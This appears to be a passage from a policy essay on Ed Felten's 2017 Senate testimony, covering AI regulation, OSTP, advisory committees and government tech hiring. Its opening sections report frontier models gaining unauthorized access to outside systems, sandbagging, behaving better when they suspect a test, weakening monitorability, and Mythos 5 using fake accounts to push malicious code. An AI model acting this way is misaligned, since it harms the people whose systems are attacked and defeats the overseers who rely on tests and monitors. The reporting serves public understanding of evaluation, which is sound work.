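Developers of the most capable models now publish a good deal about their testing, mostly in documents called system cards. The card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 covers subjects including biological threats, cybersecurity and attempts to hijack the models with hidden instructions. It also includes a report from METR, an outside evaluator (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after deployment, and developers use the findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. American regulators may take a similar approach to cars if Congress passes a bill that would require a safety case for self-driving vehicles.

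The second part of Felten's approach is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because people will use it in conditions the developer never listed. Even test conditions can be hard to control. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

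Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some relevant records, and staff discovered the fourth case only after gathering transcripts to share with METR. They then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Monitoring eventually worked, but an outside evaluator's involvement helped expose the gap in it.

EPIC's warning about evasion has become more serious, because a model today may recognize a test without anybody intending it to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write their software to detect one. AISI reported in December 2025 that models could deliberately underperform when told to, but that there was not yet evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

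A year later, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. A typical monitor is a second AI model that reviews the first model's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them, so that it can stop the first model before it causes harm. Felten's approach also depends on monitoring systems once they are in use.

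Anthropic's figures suggest that a model often behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. The company's investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and an AI judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 percent for the earlier Opus 5. But cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or whether it made the behavior better or worse. Readers of the system card therefore can't tell how far to discount the good results.

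During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models have behaved better in tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being evaluated explains the change, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

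When AISI's researchers recreated the July evaluation in simulation, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, therefore advised evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation. Good behavior is weaker evidence when a model suspects it is being tested. This is a problem for Felten's approach, in which developers support their claims mainly with tests that their systems have passed.

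Felten's approach still suits a simple loan program well, because the program cannot suspect that it is being tested, provided that someone other than the lender helps choose the property to be tested. For general-purpose models, he was right that source code would reveal little, since it would not show that a model had recognized a test. But EPIC was right that people would need more than inputs and outputs, and Anthropic had to examine its model's internal states to produce the 43 percent figure. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter and O'Keefe, 2026) argues that developers should not make AI more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinize.

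## What expertise did he say government needed?

Felten's plans for regulation and accountability both relied on officials with technical knowledge. In his oral statement, he asked for more "expertise, advice, and coordination" across the government, both to help agencies decide how to adapt regulations and to help them use AI in their own operations. Later laws and hiring programs have done more to help agencies use AI than to help them adapt regulations.

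Government needs different people to build AI tools than to regulate AI. A few good engineers can build software that sorts an agency's mail, but a bank regulator deciding whether a lender's tests are good enough must understand both statistics and lending, and notice any test the lender left out.

Castro's warning to Cruz about unprepared regulators covered education as well as finance. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's record, he wanted financial regulators to go beyond asking to see an algorithm and measure whether its results were fair and better than what people had before. He told Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, that agencies also struggled to use AI themselves. For example, a team manager who wanted automated calendaring had no good place to learn how to buy it quickly or what other agencies had found.

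In his written testimony, Felten said the National Science and Technology Council's subcommittee on machine learning and AI, which he had co-chaired, could be a "focal point" where agencies coordinated and shared ideas. He said NIST and the Commerce Department could set technical standards, write down best practices with industry and bring interested groups together, as they had for cybersecurity. None of these bodies could make a regulator rewrite a rule, and coordination takes time, as the slow progress on drone rules had shown.

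### OSTP without a director

Senator Hassan asked Felten after the hearing why OSTP mattered. President Trump had gone more than ten months without nominating anyone to lead it. She said no president had gone that long without a science adviser since Congress established the office in 1976.

Felten replied that technology was critical to nearly every area of policy, and that Congress had given OSTP the job of bringing technical advice into the White House. He listed questions that needed such advice, including how automation would affect jobs, how to improve highway safety as automated vehicles became practical, and what kinds of people the intelligence agencies would need. He also asked how to free farmers, journalists and businesses to use drones while strengthening defenses against terrorists who use them. Felten was praising his own former office, but the drone example supports his argument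 because it involves terrorism and farming, which are outside the FAA's expertise in aircraft.

Felten thought a good director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would be a trusted adviser to the president, a liaison to the agencies and an ambassador to scientists. The director should be highly respected in a technical field, have good policy judgment and be able to work in the White House's unusual legal and administrative setting. Since nobody can know every subject, the director should also recruit specialists who have "a seat at the policy table". The post stayed empty until January 2019, when the Senate confirmed Kelvin Droegemeier, a meteorologist.

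### Autonomous weapons

Felten's list also included the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons and the position the United States should take in international talks about them. Schatz had raised the subject at the end of the hearing, asking who was making these decisions in the absence of a policy, and whether it was defense contractors or individual procurement officers.

Felten said a national policy had to set out what the military should be willing to do and what safeguards its systems must have while remaining effective in battle. It also had to address adversaries who might be less careful to follow international humanitarian law. He warned that without coordination, the State Department might take its own position in arms control talks.

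Neither of them mentioned that the Pentagon already had a 2012 directive on autonomous weapons that required designers to allow for appropriate human judgment over the use of force. So the decisions were less scattered than the exchange suggested. But the directive could not settle what American diplomats should propose, so that part of Felten's argument still holds.

### Where the experts would come from

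Senator Peters asked Felten how the government could compete with the technology giants for AI experts. Felten's reply covered small companies, universities and schools, but not the government. He did address government hiring in an answer to Hassan, who had cited a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that agencies lost cybersecurity candidates because of federal hiring processes. Felten said there were many proposals to improve hiring powers, pay scales and working conditions, and to expand scholarships for students who agree to work for the government afterward, but he did not say which he preferred. He also thought AI could ease the shortage by taking over routine security work.

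He had been more specific in his April 2017 interview with Princeton University. After the disastrous launch of HealthCare.gov, the government's health insurance website, a small team of engineers fixed it within a few months, and managers gave more authority to the technical staff already there. That work led to the US Digital Service, which grew to more than 200 people and sent small teams into troubled agencies. One team helped the Department of Veterans Affairs reduce its backlog of health claims. Felten said engineers would take such jobs for a few years if they believed they could make a difference.

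Short tours in government are better suited to fixing a broken website than to regulation. The FAA took more than four years after its first general rule for small drones to allow routine flights over people, so an engineer on a two-year tour would have left before the work was half done.

Felten's larger concern was that the country trained too few experts. Companies were hiring so many academics that universities had fewer people to teach the next generation, while federal funding for AI research had stayed fairly flat. Research grants let universities hire faculty, and they fund the projects on which future researchers train. Felten told Moran that private investment in AI research was already much larger than federal investment. But he wrote that industry "cannot and does not" cover everything, and that public researchers were important for work on safety and accountability, which regulators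 would need.

He wanted every school student to have access to a good computer science course. He also called policies that kept the country attractive to foreign-born experts "among the most important steps" for American AI. These policies can add experts sooner than schooling can, because some immigrants arrive with doctorates, while a ten-year-old who took a first computing class in 2017 might finish one in the mid-2030s.

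Training more experts would not by itself bring them into government, since companies could hire them too. Pay and hiring rules are therefore more important to Felten's plan for regulation than the single sentence he gave them suggests.

### A commission or an advisory committee

Senators proposed two ways to organize this expertise. Schatz wanted an independent commission and warned that without one, the agencies risked "bureaucratic turf wars" and inconsistent rules. Cantwell and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, preferred an advisory committee. They introduced their bill with Senator Markey on the day of the hearing, and two House members introduced a companion version.

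U.S. Congress' *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* would have required the secretary of commerce to appoint 19 voting members to an advisory committee: six from industry, six from civil society, five from academia or research and two from labor. They would have had 540 days to report on subjects including jobs, bias, privacy, legal responsibility and whether technology was outpacing the law. The committee could have advised Congress and the agencies to make changes but could not have required any. Eight federal bodies would have had nonvoting seats, including NIST and the Transportation Department. The Defense and State Departments were not among them, so the committee would have been a poor place to work out a policy on weapons.

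The sponsors argued that no part of the federal government had "ownership" of AI's advancement. Ryan Calo, who had told PBS that one law could not cover all of AI, called the bill "very thoughtful and timely" in a statement released by Senator Maria Cantwell's office (*Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill*, 2017). In a statement from his think tank, ITIF, Castro also welcomed the bill as a step toward a national strategy. Felten endorsed neither proposal in his testimony or written answers.

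Techdirt's *Washington's Growing AI Anxiety* praised the bill's moderation but doubted that 19 people, only five of them academics, could properly study more than a dozen subjects in a year and a half. It also objected to writing a definition of AI into law, because later laws might copy it. The definition was loose. It included "systems that think like humans", with neural networks as an example, and it appeared on the same day that Felten told the Senate that successful AI does not think like a human.

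Techdirt preferred separate committees in different agencies, such as one at the Justice Department on risk assessment and one at the Labor Department on displaced workers. This would have suited Felten's approach to regulation better than either Senate proposal, since it would have put advisers next to the officials who write the rules. Techdirt admitted that the committees might duplicate work. It thought Schatz's commission would meet too much resistance from industry and the political right, and it suggested reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until lawmakers stopped funding it in 1995.

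### What Congress passed

The 2017 bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017). Its sponsors tried again in 2020 with a version that the Commerce Committee approved in July, but LegiScan's *Legislative Research* shows that it went no further.

The idea survived in the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (U.S. Code, 2020), which took effect in January 2021 and required the commerce secretary to set up a National AI Advisory Committee. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page lists the AI workforce, accountability and legal rights among the committee's subjects. The act also required OSTP's director to establish an office with "sufficient staff" to support the national initiative. The White House expanded a committee it had launched in 2018 to coordinate federal AI work, and made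 it permanent.

Congress did not create Schatz's commission, but it passed his AI in Government Act, which was enacted on 27 December 2020 according to AGORA's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020). The law expanded an office in the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying and property, to give other agencies technical help. It also required the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, to identify the skills AI work requires and to create or update a job category for it, according to the Office of Senator Schatz (*Schatz, Gardner, Portman, Peters, Klobuchar Bill to Improve Federal Government's Use*). Agencies use these categories when they advertise jobs and set qualifications. According to *Senate Report 116-225* (U.S. Senate), an earlier version of the act aimed to promote the government's own use of AI, the second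 of Felten's two purposes.

NIST did much of what Felten had suggested. In January 2023 it published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and later that year the Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute at NIST to evaluate advanced models. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

All this matched Felten's advice in substance, but there is little reason to think his testimony caused it. The FUTURE of AI Act's sponsors had written their bill before he spoke, and Schatz and Castro were asking for similar things. Felten's clearest contribution was the interagency group he had set up earlier at the White House.

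### Advisers and engineers since 2025

Since 2025, the second Trump administration has cut back on outside advice, ending more than 100 science-focused advisory committees, according to a *Nature* analysis cited in Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026). The administration also fired members of the board that oversees the National Science Foundation, AP reported. The foundation pays for much of the university research that Felten wanted to protect.

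The National AI Advisory Committee still formally exists. Early in Trump's second term, it approved a draft list of ten priorities for the president, according to FedScoop. As of July 2026, it had no meetings scheduled, according to NIST's page for the committee. The president's separate science and technology council includes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sergey Brin of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to MediaPost's *Amid AI Shakeup, Trump Names Big Tech Advisory Panel*. They know the technology well, but their companies have a large stake in how the government treats it. Felten had valued public research partly because it kept the latest knowledge from belonging to a few companies.

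The administration also dismantled much of the model that Felten had admired. In January 2025 Trump turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, the base for Elon Musk's cost-cutting campaign, and 21 of its technologists resigned together the next month. In March the General Services Administration closed 18F, its team of software specialists.

In December 2025 OPM began recruiting again through Tech Force, a program that brings early-career technologists into government for two years. It aimed for a first cohort of 1,000. Only about 60 had started work by June 2026, and about 500 by mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said the program was "going really well". The Energy Department's chief information officer complained of lengthy onboarding. Another official said that veterans' preference,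 the advantage federal hiring rules give former service members, had made recruitment difficult. Felten had told Hassan that the government would keep facing hiring problems of this kind.

Tech Force already has more than twice as many people as the US Digital Service had when Felten praised it. But he also wanted advisers with "deep domain knowledge", which few people early in their careers have had time to acquire. In August 2026 OPM told agencies to put technology recruiting at the center of their staffing plans and set a goal that at least a third of outside hires across the government should be early in their careers, as Newhouse (2026) reported in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*. This may give agencies the engineers they need to build their own systems, but they will still need experienced people to judge the systems of a carmaker or a bank.
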